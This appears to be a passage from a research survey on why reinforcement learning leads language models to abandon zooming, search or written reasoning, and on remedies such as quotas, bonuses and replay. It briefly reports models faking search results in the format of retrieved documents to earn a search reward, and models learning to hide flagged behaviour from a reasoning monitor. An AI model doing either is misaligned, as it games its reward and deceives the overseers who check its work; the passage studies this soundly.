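But the model mostly learned to keep tool calls from turning right answers into wrong ones, and its calls became only slightly more likely to fix a wrong answer. That small increase somewhat understates the tool's benefit, because the questions a model still gets wrong become harder as it improves. On the questions that the models had failed before training, calls led to right answers much more often by the end, but there was little improvement on those they still couldn't answer without the tool.

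After training, Qwen2.5-VL also missed many chances to zoom. The researchers looked at 370 questions that it got wrong before and after training, with or without the tool. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those and judged that it should have used the tool on 82. When it did zoom and still failed, about half of the crops showed the wrong region, and more than a third contained enough evidence to answer correctly.

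A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more often, but the extra calls spoiled more right answers as well as fixing more wrong ones. The bonus had little effect on Qwen3-VL. A larger bonus might have had a different effect, though this result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model that zooms in more often doesn't necessarily zoom in better.

#### Too many calls

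Training can also produce too much tool use. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after reinforcement learning, called tools even for trivial questions. A training method that penalised calls on questions the model could have answered unaided reduced unnecessary use and improved accuracy across nine benchmarks. How often a model uses tools is therefore not enough to tell whether it needs them or has lost something valuable.

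The number of tool calls can fall for good reasons too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest models in its comparison reasoned for longer before acting and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. Weaker models tended to call tools often after little reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that making fewer calls caused the better results, but a developer who tracked only the average number of calls could mistake such an improvement for abandonment. The share of rollouts with at least one working call would be a better measure, ideally alongside a test of whether the call's result affected the answer.

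### What separates growth from loss

Three conditions seem to matter most: how well the model uses the tool at the start, how many tasks need it, and how good the direct alternative is. The figures from *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* show how they interact. If a model called the tool on every question, this would raise its accuracy when

share it gets wrong without the tool × chance that a call fixes the answer > share it gets right × chance that a call spoils it

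Indiscriminate tool use raises a model's score only if the model fails enough questions without the tool. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL would have had to fail about 80% of questions to break even, but it failed about 52%, so indiscriminate use would have lowered its score. After training, the break-even point was 25% and it failed 37%, so indiscriminate use would have raised its score. The same was true before training for Qwen3-VL, which already knew the tool. Its break-even point was 28% and it failed 47%.

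These figures are rough because the models chose when to call the tool, and the chance of fixing an answer is especially uncertain for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL (95% confidence interval about 3% to 17%). The baseline was also a prompt that doesn't mention the tool, whereas every rollout in training sees the tool's instructions. Including those instructions while blocking the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 5.8 points, so some of the tool's apparent disadvantage would also have affected rollouts that made no calls. This may help explain why training didn't eliminate calls.

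When a model starts out more skilled with a tool, its calls are more likely to correct a wrong answer and less likely to spoil a right one. Demonstrations gave the model with the calculator this advantage. But skill alone doesn't ensure that a model keeps using a tool. Su and colleagues' model stopped using its tools despite training on 5,500 tool demonstrations, and Mini-o3 stopped using its zoom despite much more extensive training.

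The share of training questions that required zooming may explain why Qwen2.5-VL kept zooming in one experiment and stopped in the other. About 80% of the questions in the crop-and-zoom study came from collections of high-resolution images chosen to encourage zooming, whereas Su and colleagues say that many of theirs could be answered without it. The experiments also differed in their tools, prompts and training settings, so other explanations are possible.

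The better a model answers without a tool, the fewer wrong answers the tool can fix, and training often improves those direct answers. Qwen3-VL's benefit from having the tool shrank from 8.3 points to 4.9, mainly because the model got better at answering without it. A tool can therefore become less useful even when the model is no worse at using it. This affects web search less, because practice at answering directly doesn't supply facts that the model has never seen.

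None of these experiments varied one condition while holding the other two fixed. A useful test would give copies of one model the same demonstrations, then train each copy with a different proportion of questions that need a crop. If that proportion is what matters, the copies should keep zooming above some threshold and stop below it, and better demonstrations should lower that threshold.

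## Whether models stop writing out their working during training

A model can stop writing out its working, or give up the kind that is easiest to check, even though written working doesn't depend on a tool that can fail. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this with language models they built from scratch, so they knew which kinds of solution each model had seen.

The models were small, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Their training text combined general mathematics with up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as programs, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary prose. Each set has its own tags and formatting, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which one a model was imitating. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics questions, with a reward of 1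 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### One format takes over

In every mixture, one format quickly displaced the others. In a 150-million-parameter model already trained on all three sets, TinyGSM programs became the dominant format within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), which was also when accuracy rose fastest. The dominant format was usually the one that had been most accurate at the start.

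| Model | Worked solutions in its training text | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM programs |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | TinyGSM programs, from 28% of answers at the start |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | OpenMathInstruct1 programs, although they were less accurate at the start |
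| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose, although it was the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM at the start |

The models in the second and third rows began reinforcement learning with a similar split between the two formats but settled on different ones. The model that chose the less accurate format finished with lower accuracy, which fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning. The failure lowered accuracy, but because both formats were programs, it made little difference to how easily someone could check the answers.

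The larger model did move from programs to prose, which nobody can check by running it. It also ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose, while a small one depends on simple code. The two-method model would not predict that prose would replace code, because prose was rare and less accurate at the start. Prose may have improved very quickly, or the initial accuracy comparison may be misleading, because the model chose the format for each question and may have used prose on harder ones.

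A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model slowed the shift to TinyGSM programs. With ten times the usual penalty, the small model still ended up writing mostly TinyGSM programs, but it kept writing some answers in prose. Its accuracy with one attempt per question was about the same as with the usual penalty. Its pass@64 held steady instead of declining by the end of training.

Training can also change how a model writes within a format. A model previously trained only on TinyGSM began to follow that dataset's conventions more closely. These include repeating the question at the top of each program and adding no other comments. Comments often help a person understand a program, but the reward didn't depend on them.

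These runs are good evidence that a model can lock into one format early, but they are not evidence of a learning trap. Zhao and colleagues never made a model keep practising the losing format to see whether that format would overtake the other. In the run that went wrong, the losing format was ahead at the start, so that run fails even the first condition of the four-part test.

### Models that can reason at length or answer at once

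Some models have two ways of answering, and the first token they write determines which one they use. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer in both ways, with one token starting a long chain of reasoning and another starting a short solution. Reinforcement learning was then used to teach the model when to use each. A correct short answer received a reward of 1, a correct long answer slightly less, and a wrong answer of either kind −1.

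Under ordinary GRPO, long reasoning almost disappeared. Within 120 steps, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses sampled at each step were long. The model gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike, although long reasoning had been more accurate. After a typical warm start, the model solved 26% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with long reasoning and 8% with short answers.

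Fang and colleagues attribute this to how their version of GRPO averages the update over each response's tokens. The first token of a 4,000-token response gets an eighth of the weight of the first token of a 500-token response, so short responses dominate the training that teaches the model to choose between long and short ones.

Unequal weights alone wouldn't make the less accurate method win, but they can if wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. Here is an invented group of eight, with the small bonus for short answers left out:

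| Responses | Length in tokens | Advantage each | Total credit to the first token, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 long, right | 4,000 | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| 1 long, wrong | 8,000 | −1.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 short, right | 500 | +0.75 | +3.00 |
| 2 short, wrong | 1,000 | −1.25 | −2.50 |

Long reasoning is right in three of four attempts and short answers in two of four, yet the first token of the short option gets a total of +0.50, compared with +0.41 for the long option. If the model initially chose the two options equally often, the update would favour short answers. With equal weights, the totals would be +1 for long reasoning and −1 for short answers.

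When Fang and colleagues gave the first token the same weight in every response, the collapse did not occur. The model at first used long reasoning more often, because long reasoning was more accurate. Later its short answers improved, and it moved back towards them on questions that were easy enough. By the end it reasoned at length on all the AIME problems but on only 13% of GSM8K's school maths questions, and it was about as accurate on both as the model it started from.

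This is a rare recorded case of a behaviour that started at a disadvantage, declined and then recovered during training, but the behaviour was answering briefly, which gives a checker less to work with. Fang and colleagues also warn against letting the model choose too quickly between short answers and long reasoning. With practice, it would learn to answer some questions briefly that it can't yet, but a model that switches early to long reasoning never gets that practice. They illustrate the warning with a run that gave the first token 500 times as much weight. The model's choices did change sooner in that run, but Fang and colleagues don't measure how many short answers would have improved.

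Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ARM*, saw a collapse in the opposite direction. They taught models four formats: a direct answer, brief reasoning, code and long reasoning. Under ordinary GRPO, the models were using long reasoning for almost everything after about 10 steps. Wu and colleagues also averaged the update over each response's tokens, so this averaging doesn't always favour short answers. Their reward didn't favour short answers, and direct answers did badly on anything harder than common-sense questions.

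Wu and colleagues then trained models with a bonus that kept the rarer formats in use. Afterwards, they made the 7-billion-parameter model answer in each format, which comes close to the test that *Echo Chamber* lacks.

| Format | Accuracy on MATH | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 23.1% | 46.2% | 13 |
| Brief reasoning | 70.9% | 65.9% | 428 |
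| Code | 65.9% | 67.5% | 497 |
| Long reasoning | 77.2% | 74.5% | 1,047 |

Even after the extra practice, code was seven points behind long reasoning on average and matched it on only one set of common-sense questions. More practice might have closed the gap, and the formats didn't necessarily get equal amounts. But on this evidence, ordinary training's shift towards long reasoning was justified if only accuracy mattered, and a developer who wanted code that people could run would have had to accept more wrong answers.

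### Responses that get shorter and then longer

In January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues reported that a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stopped writing code during training. They trained it on 8,000 problems with no demonstrations. Its responses were long at first because it tended to mix prose and code. Training quickly discouraged the mixture, so responses got shorter. The responses then grew steadily longer, and the model began to reconsider its own steps. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 52.4% to 77.2%.

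Here the model replaced one kind of checkable working with another. Zeng and colleagues describe the mixture as an inappropriate format, but they don't report how accurate the code was, or train a second model that kept it. We therefore can't tell from their account whether the format would always have been worse or just needed practice.

Training doesn't always push Qwen2.5-Math-7B away from code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, discusses runs in which the model improved by 21.4 percentage points on a 500-problem version of MATH even though its rewards were random. With correct rewards, it improved by 29.1 points. One explanation for the gain from random rewards is that the limits on each update amplified the model's existing preference for code-style reasoning. Others are that the model had already seen the test problems, or that it was strong to begin with.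 The review leaves the question open.

Similar dips appear in models that reason about images and video. *STAR-R1* (2025) describes a model that had to work out how objects changed between two pictures. It began with wordy descriptions of many objects, cut them to a sentence about one object, and then lengthened them again as it learned to compare every object in turn. The final reasoning was more systematic than the original, so a fall in length early in a run doesn't mean the model has permanently stopped writing out useful working.

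Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) report the best-known video example in *Video-R1*, where response length fell early in training, then rose and levelled off. They guess that the model dropped a poor reasoning style learned from demonstrations and found a better one. But their reward included a bonus of 0.2 for right answers between 320 and 512 tokens long. Without the bonus, responses kept getting shorter, and average benchmark performance was lower.

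This case is the closest one here to a learning trap for written working, because ordinary training reduced the behaviour and keeping it in use produced a better model. However, Feng and colleagues don't show that longer reasoning earned less reward at first or that it improved with practice. As in the Pixel Reasoner experiment, the bonus may also have helped by producing updates from groups that would otherwise have produced none.

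Other work on images suggests that longer reasoning often does little to improve performance. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made Qwen2.5-VL more accurate without making its reasoning longer. Rewarding longer or shorter correct answers changed length greatly but accuracy only slightly. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that an instruction-tuned model's responses shrank early and stayed "short and trivial" while its accuracy rose. Rewarding longer responses produced more text but no better answers. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a robot-control model wrote less and less as its success rate rose from about 82% to 96%.

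In these cases the model stopped writing text that did little to raise its score. People who wanted to read the reasoning still lost something, but more practice at writing it probably would not have made it raise the score much.

### Why rewards for right answers often lengthen working

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to abandon written working comes from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote steadily longer reasoning during training, though part of its reward was for using reasoning tags. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) dropped that reward and rewarded only correct answers. Its starting model already followed the requested format most of the time, and training soon made it do so more often. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), the average response grew from about 700 to about 1,000 tokens.

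A model may still write out its reasoning during training when the prompt turns reasoning off. Qwen3 models normally reason at length before answering, but a developer can turn this off with an empty reasoning block in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models with reasoning turned off, using GRPO on mathematics problems, in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on AIME problems.

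| | Reasoning off, before training | Reasoning off, after training | Original model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Tokens per response | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | About 120–130 |

The model started to reason in its visible answer instead. Zhu and colleagues argue that most of the improvement came from reviving this old ability rather than learning a new one. They found a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. Resetting that part to its original values removed 75% of the improvement. When they exaggerated the changes that training had made to the model's weights, accuracy rose to at most 72%, below the original model's 74%. Many of the exaggerated models' responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open.

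Long reasoning can survive training in a case like this because it raises reward immediately. In the two-method model with a learning rate of 0.1, a method that starts 0.3 ahead of its rival would go from being used in 20% of attempts to 90% after about 660 attempts, whereas the one that started 0.3 behind needed about 22,000 just to catch up.

The Qwen3 models had also already practised writing out their working in earlier training. Models without that practice have still been pretrained on many worked solutions, so writing out steps is more familiar to them than a new tool call. A model can also lengthen its reasoning a little at a time. One extra check can turn a wrong answer into a right one without the model first having to learn a new format, whereas a crop with impossible coordinates returns nothing useful. This last difference is an inference that none of these experiments tests.

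A strict format can remove this advantage. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained ten open models and found that rewarding a required format can hold back models that struggle with it at first. It therefore gave the weaker models a simpler prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

Growth in length is weaker evidence than it looks, because responses can grow longer even when the extra words don't help. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that GRPO's arithmetic encourages longer responses when the advantage is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. A model that mostly fails may therefore write more whether or not this helps. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds that models increasingly write unnecessary reasoning on trivial questions as training continues. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a training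 method that matched or beat GRPO on school mathematics with responses of roughly 120 to 180 tokens, while GRPO's were usually 200 to 500.

Zhu and colleagues' results are less open to this objection. Among responses to the same question, the ones GRPO reinforced looked more like the model's normal reasoning than the ones it discouraged. Removing the revived activity also removed most of the accuracy gain, so the reasoning wasn't just padding.

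### When developers penalise length

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often reward models for keeping it short. If a model then writes out less of its working, the cause is the penalty on length rather than early failure. A model that fails at something new can improve, but a length penalty applies to good and bad reasoning alike, so writing out detail lowers the reward for as long as the developer keeps the penalty in place.

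Fang and colleagues' reward gives 1 for a right short answer, 1 − γ for a right long answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A short answer that is right more than 1 − γ/2 of the time therefore earns more on average than a long answer that is always right. With γ = 0.2, the threshold is 90%. If the model can answer a question briefly and be right 95% of the time, long reasoning would earn less however much the model practised it, so a developer who wanted to see the working would have to change the reward.

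The clearest way to separate the two causes is to run the same training with and without the penalty. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) did this with a model that answers questions about images. The model's responses grew at a roughly constant rate without the penalty and stayed short with it. Early failures were therefore evidently not the reason it stopped writing out its working.

Some penalties make models stop writing out their working altogether. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failed attempt that rewarded shorter reasoning more than longer reasoning within each group. The model learned to leave the reasoning section empty and guess. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties often cause a sudden drop in both length and accuracy. When every answer in a group is right, even a tiny penalty can have a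 large effect under GRPO, for the same reason that Su and colleagues' small bonus could.

Milder length penalties leave most of the reasoning in place. *Leash* (2025) used a penalty that adjusts during training to cut a small model's average response on AIME problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Phrases such as "recheck" fell from 9.38 to 3.69, roughly in proportion to length. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), another language model classified the steps in the reasoning. Backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while verification and subgoal setting held steady. Someone reading these shorter solutions could still follow the main steps but would see fewer abandoned attempts, which can matter when checking how the model arrived at its approach.

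A limit on response length can have a temporary effect. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) starts training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which lowers test scores at first and teaches the model to compress its reasoning. Later stages raise the limit to 16,000 and then 24,000.

Responses can also shrink without a length penalty. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) gave more weight to moderately easy problems during training, and the model's solutions became nearly half as long with no loss of accuracy on the 2025 AIME. A developer who sees reasoning get shorter should therefore check the training problems as well as the reward.

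### Whether the working still informs a reader

A model can keep writing pages of working that reveal little about how it reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test for this before and after reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B.

*Causal importance* is how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference over all the cut-off points, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between probabilities. Suppose the full reasoning gives the final answer a probability of 95%. If the calculation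 uses natural logarithms, the difference is 0.49 at a cut-off point where the probability is 5%, and 0.005 where it is 90%.

*Sufficiency* is whether another reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

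Training made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the model began writing out slopes, line equations and intersections that a reader could verify. On a matrix-rearranging task, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

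The most likely explanation is that the model didn't need the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly, and on the tasks where both measures ended up low, it did about as well or better. The unneeded reasoning is like a crop that a model requests but doesn't use. On such tasks, the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep its working informative.

Reasoning also rarely improved on tasks where it began uninformative, which resembles the lock-in that Zhao and colleagues found. A small amount of supervised training on good examples raised both measures, and they kept rising during reinforcement learning. The model could therefore produce more informative working, but ordinary training hadn't led it to do so. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two measures, the model's reasoning became more informative and its accuracy matched that of ordinary training. More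 informative working thus seems to have neither lowered nor raised the model's final accuracy. This is a different problem from a learning trap, in which the neglected behaviour would end up better. Here, the ordinary reward didn't depend on how informative the working was, although people care about that.

The setup makes this result somewhat more likely, because many of the puzzles are easy enough for a model to learn without reasoning and the main model is small. Frontier models face problems that they can't solve without writing out steps, and uninformative reasoning would lower their reward on those problems. Emmons and colleagues found high scores for legibility and coverage, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning can leave working readable. However, they looked only at finished models, so they couldn't tell whether training had made the working more or less readable. The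 steady rates of verification and subgoal-setting under a length penalty also suggest little change, but they measure which kinds of step a model writes, not whether its answer depends on them.

Written working can also become less informative because developers train against what it reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that when training penalises a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model can learn to keep the bad behaviour and write about it less legibly. Candid reasoning then lowers the model's reward throughout training, because the penalty applies however well the model reasons.

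## Remedies and what they cost

Denrell and March showed that anything that weakens a learner's habit of repeating its successes also weakens the bias against options with poor early results. People and organisations choose new and risky options more often if they adapt more slowly, adapt less precisely or remember their results less reliably. But a learner that gives a promising option more time also spends longer on options that are poor now and will stay poor.

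*Cautious Exploitation*, a later simulation study of organisations, examined when slow updating is worth this drawback. When results were noisy, organisations did well if they changed their beliefs slowly and nearly always chose the option they currently believed was best, because a single bad result then rarely made them abandon a good option. The advantage shrank somewhat when payoffs changed over time, and organisations needed deliberate exploration instead when one trial revealed an option's value. A tool's payoff changes while a model is still learning to use it, so slow updating probably helps such a tool less than it helps a good tool that had an unlucky start.

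### Slower, less precise and more forgetful training

Lowering the learning rate slows adaptation, but it may not stop the checkable method from becoming rare. In the two-method model, halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 made the method 16 times as common when it caught up as it had been at the higher rate, but that calculation assumed it needed 400 uses to catch up at either rate. In a language model, the updates that change how often it zooms also improve its zooming. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of uses needed, the practice deficit doubles too. Training then takes longer, and the method becomes just as rare as before, because its rarity depends on the learning rate multiplied by the deficit.

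A better remedy would slow the model's choice between methods without slowing its practice. Fang and colleagues gave a separate weight to the first token, which determines how their model answers. A low weight might have this effect, but they didn't test it for this purpose.

For a language model, less precise adaptation could mean sampling tokens more randomly. An imprecise learner in an organisation sometimes picks a different option. A model that samples more randomly may do the same, but it also picks different tokens in the middle of a tool call, where one wrong bracket can make the call fail. It may therefore try the tool more often but get worse results from it.

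Forgetting is the hardest protection to apply to a policy, because a policy keeps no list of past results to forget. The nearest equivalent is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In *Echo Chamber*, this penalty preserved some prose answers. It pulls the model back towards its original tendency to use a tool, but also towards its original lack of skill with it. A model that has already had a warm start is therefore a better reference model than one that has never used the tool. Training without the penalty is also risky. In *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a base model trained to search for information with the penalty set to zero sometimes wrote nonsense late in training.

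### Building the skill first

A warm start reduces the initial gap, and even a modest reduction can greatly shrink the practice deficit. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to follow an unusual structure for very long reasoning. Reward rose steadily in runs with a warm start, but training collapsed without one.

Demonstrations teach a model how to do something more reliably than when to do it. Wu and colleagues found that after supervised training on four answer formats, their models used each format about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The most common format was the direct answer, which was right only 35.2% of the time on questions of medium difficulty. Demonstrations can also teach a bad rule about when to use a behaviour. To avoid this, *AdaThinking-E* (2026) gave its model two demonstrations for every question, one with written reasoning and one without, and used reinforcement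 learning to teach it which to choose.

A model may also copy the form of a behaviour without serving its purpose. Song and colleagues trained one model on 4,768 demonstrations, most of which included a search, and another by reinforcement learning. They asked both when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained on demonstrations assumed that this was George III, searched for the date of his death and reported it. The other model first searched for who the last king was, found William IV, and then looked up when he died. Someone checking the wrong answer could still see from the search log that the first model never looked up who the last king was.

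#### Practice before competition

Developers can also reward the behaviour by itself for a while, instead of using demonstrations. Song and colleagues did this in the first of two training stages. On 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for following the required format. Right answers earned nothing, so answering from memory had no advantage over searching. The second stage used 8,148 questions and replaced the reward for searching with one for how closely the answer's words matched the reference answer.

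When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage, their Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly. After both stages, it correctly answered 74.6% of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The best earlier method using the same model scored 43.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the first stage's effect on accuracy, but the experiment shows that 350 practice questions can be enough to keep a behaviour in use.

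Rewarding a model just for searching can lead it to fake searches. Song and colleagues saw models write their own "retrieved" documents, in the format reserved for search results, without sending a query, so they added a format rule against this. An invented document is worse for a checker than no document, so the search log should come from the search program, never from the model's own text.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* rewards the quality of each call during the practice stage. For zooming, it compares the model's crop with a known box around the relevant object:

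score = 2 × overlap / (2 × overlap + 0.1 × extra area + 1 × missed area)

A crop that contains the whole object but is four times too large scores 0.87. One that covers exactly half of the object scores 0.67, because missing part of the object is penalised ten times as heavily as including unnecessary background. But returning the whole picture would score only 0.17 if the object filled 1% of it.

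The model must also identify which crop shows each object. Half of the tool reward depends on the best crop it made, and the other half on the crop it identifies. This trains the model to point to its evidence, which a checker needs it to do.

The second stage rewards only right answers and correct formatting. The model typically called its tools more often as this stage went on, even though it got no bonus for doing so. When the researchers instead combined the tool and accuracy rewards in a single stage, models often went back to using text instead of tools. This is good evidence for letting a model practise a behaviour before rewarding the model for accuracy.

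The method requires developers to know where the model should look. The researchers lacked this information for two sets of chart questions and had to leave them out of the first stage. The method would be harder still to apply to written working, where many different steps could be right. The second stage does nothing to protect tool use, so if using the tool still earned less reward than answering directly, the model could stop using it again.

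### Guaranteeing attempts

People often retry things they dislike because someone makes them. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of the theory, gives the example of a boss whose instructions expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. In training, a quota does the same by reserving a fixed share of the rollouts on each question for the behaviour.

In the two-method model with a learning rate of 0.1, the checkable method needed about 22,000 attempts to catch up. Reserving one rollout in every group of eight for it would give it the necessary 400 uses in 3,200 attempts. The total reward lost would still be 60, because the method would earn less over the same 400 uses, but the loss would come sooner. If the method never improved, reward would be lower by an average of 0.0375 per attempt for as long as the quota stayed in place.

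*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a quota to teach models when to skip long reasoning. The starting models always reasoned at length, so ordinary training never sampled a short answer or tested whether one was good enough. Zhang and colleagues forced half of the responses to each question to begin with the marker that ends the reasoning section, and the other half to begin with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". They point out that this stops the model from settling on one mode even if the other might have a greater advantage later. Settling early in this way is what happens in a learning trap.

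The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems. The first two columns are for the original model, and the last two are for the model after training.

| Problems | Accuracy with long reasoning | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after training | Share answered without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 99.6% |
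| MATH500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 92.0% | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 53.5% | 24.2% | 55.6% | 6.3% |

Here the quota reduced the amount of written working, but the same method could protect working that a model had begun to skip. A checker also loses less than the last column suggests, because the model still writes a short solution, averaging 426 tokens, when it skips the reasoning section.

A quota is harder to apply to tool use than to reasoning. One forced token is enough to switch between long reasoning and a short answer, but forcing the marker that opens a tool call doesn't make the rest of the call work. If the forced calls fail, the update may teach the model to avoid opening them. The model would then become less likely to use the tool unforced, while the quota kept usage steady, and tool use would collapse when the quota ended. Developers could prevent this by leaving the forced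 marker out of the update while still training on the rest of the call.

#### Encouraging variety in general

Entropy terms and wider clipping encourage variety without targeting a particular behaviour. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the update stops increasing it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the limit on increases so that rare tokens can recover faster.

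DAPO's wider limit doesn't help if the rare behaviour fails when the model tries it, because there is then no increase to limit. Kim and colleagues' model nearly stopped zooming despite the wider limit, and did so again when they added an entropy term that improved its accuracy. The model could raise its entropy by varying its text, and its rollouts did repeat word sequences less often than those from ordinary training or training with a tool bonus. Encouraging variety in general may therefore help a model find better answers, but developers who want to keep a particular behaviour need something that targets it.

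### Paying for attempts

A bonus leaves the model free to choose but raises the reward for choosing a neglected behaviour. Wu and colleagues' bonus, which kept their four formats in use, multiplies the reward for a right answer by

(group size / number of responses in that format) × a fading factor

The fading factor lowers the multiplier to 1 by the end of training. If only one response in a group of eight uses code and is right, its reward is 8 at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 1 at the end, while wrong answers always earn zero.

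At the start, this bonus roughly balances the formats when each one's share of the responses is proportional to its accuracy. For example, if one format is right 10% of the time and makes up one response in eight, and another is right 70% of the time and makes up the other seven, both earn an average of 0.8. A weak format can therefore persist at a small share, but one that never succeeds gets no help from the bonus and would need a warm start first.

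After this training, Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 72.0% of questions correctly, compared with 73.2% after ordinary GRPO, and used about a third fewer tokens. When they told it to reason at length, it scored 74.5%, so preserving the other formats had not harmed its most accurate one. If the bonus had not faded, it could have kept rewarding a less accurate format just because it was rare. But the bonus disappears completely only at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formats would have survived much further training without it.

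The opposite approach is to penalise rollouts that skip the behaviour. *ParaVT* (2026) reports that in ordinary training on video questions, a model's tool calls fell from 2.5 per rollout to zero by the seventh step. With a penalty for skipping tools, the model kept calling them, but the calls remained poorly formatted. With the paper's full method, the model made between 0.1 and 0.5 calls per rollout, and its formatting score rose to 0.41. This was less tool use than at the start, but a checker would probably learn more from a few well-formed calls than from many broken ones.

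Developers can also make the bonus depend on the answer. *SIGHT* (2026), which trains models to search, adds 0.1 to the reward for searching only if the answer earns at least some credit. This removes the incentive to search and then answer badly, but a model can still collect the bonus by running a pointless search before giving an answer it could have given without searching. A behaviour that rarely succeeds at first also earns the bonus less often early in training, when it most needs reinforcement.

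Support for a behaviour can lead a model to overuse it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say in *R1-Searcher++* that models trained to search often rely on it too much and neglect what they already know. They added a reward for the correct responses to each question that used the fewest searches. Together with a warm start and a method for memorising search results, this cut the number of searches by 42.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model became cheaper to run, but when it answers from memory, the reader has no source to check.

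### Reusing earlier successes

A behaviour that has become rare produces few new successes, but developers can save the old ones. At the rates that Su and colleagues measured before training, eight rollouts on each of their 15,000 questions would contain about 5,600 correct zooms. Developers could store these early on and keep training the model to reproduce them after it had nearly stopped zooming. Supervised Replay, one of the three parts of TACA, works this way for tool calls.

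In some of the stored successes, the model will have made a useless crop and reached the right answer by luck. Replaying these rollouts teaches it to make useless crops. Developers could reduce this by keeping only rollouts whose crop made the right answer more likely. Old successes also come from an earlier, less skilled version of the model, so replaying them for too long could hold the current model back.

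The choice of what to replay determines which behaviour survives. *R1-Searcher++* takes correct rollouts that used search and has a second model rewrite them to reach the answer by reasoning alone. It then trains the main model on these rewrites, with a low weight so that the model doesn't stop searching altogether. This replay moves information from search results into the model's memory, which readers can't check the way they can check a source.

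### Choosing tasks that need the behaviour

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the training questions matter. Long reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but by 29.3 on AIME competition problems. A model trained mostly on school mathematics would get little reward for writing out long reasoning, while one trained on competition problems would quickly lose reward if it stopped.

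Song and colleagues tested this directly in their first search experiment. They sorted questions by how many attempts an existing model needed to answer them correctly. In one training set, they replaced the questions that took more than 20 attempts with ones that took 10 to 20. The model trained on this easier set searched less and wrote shorter responses. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 58.8%, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on the harder questions.

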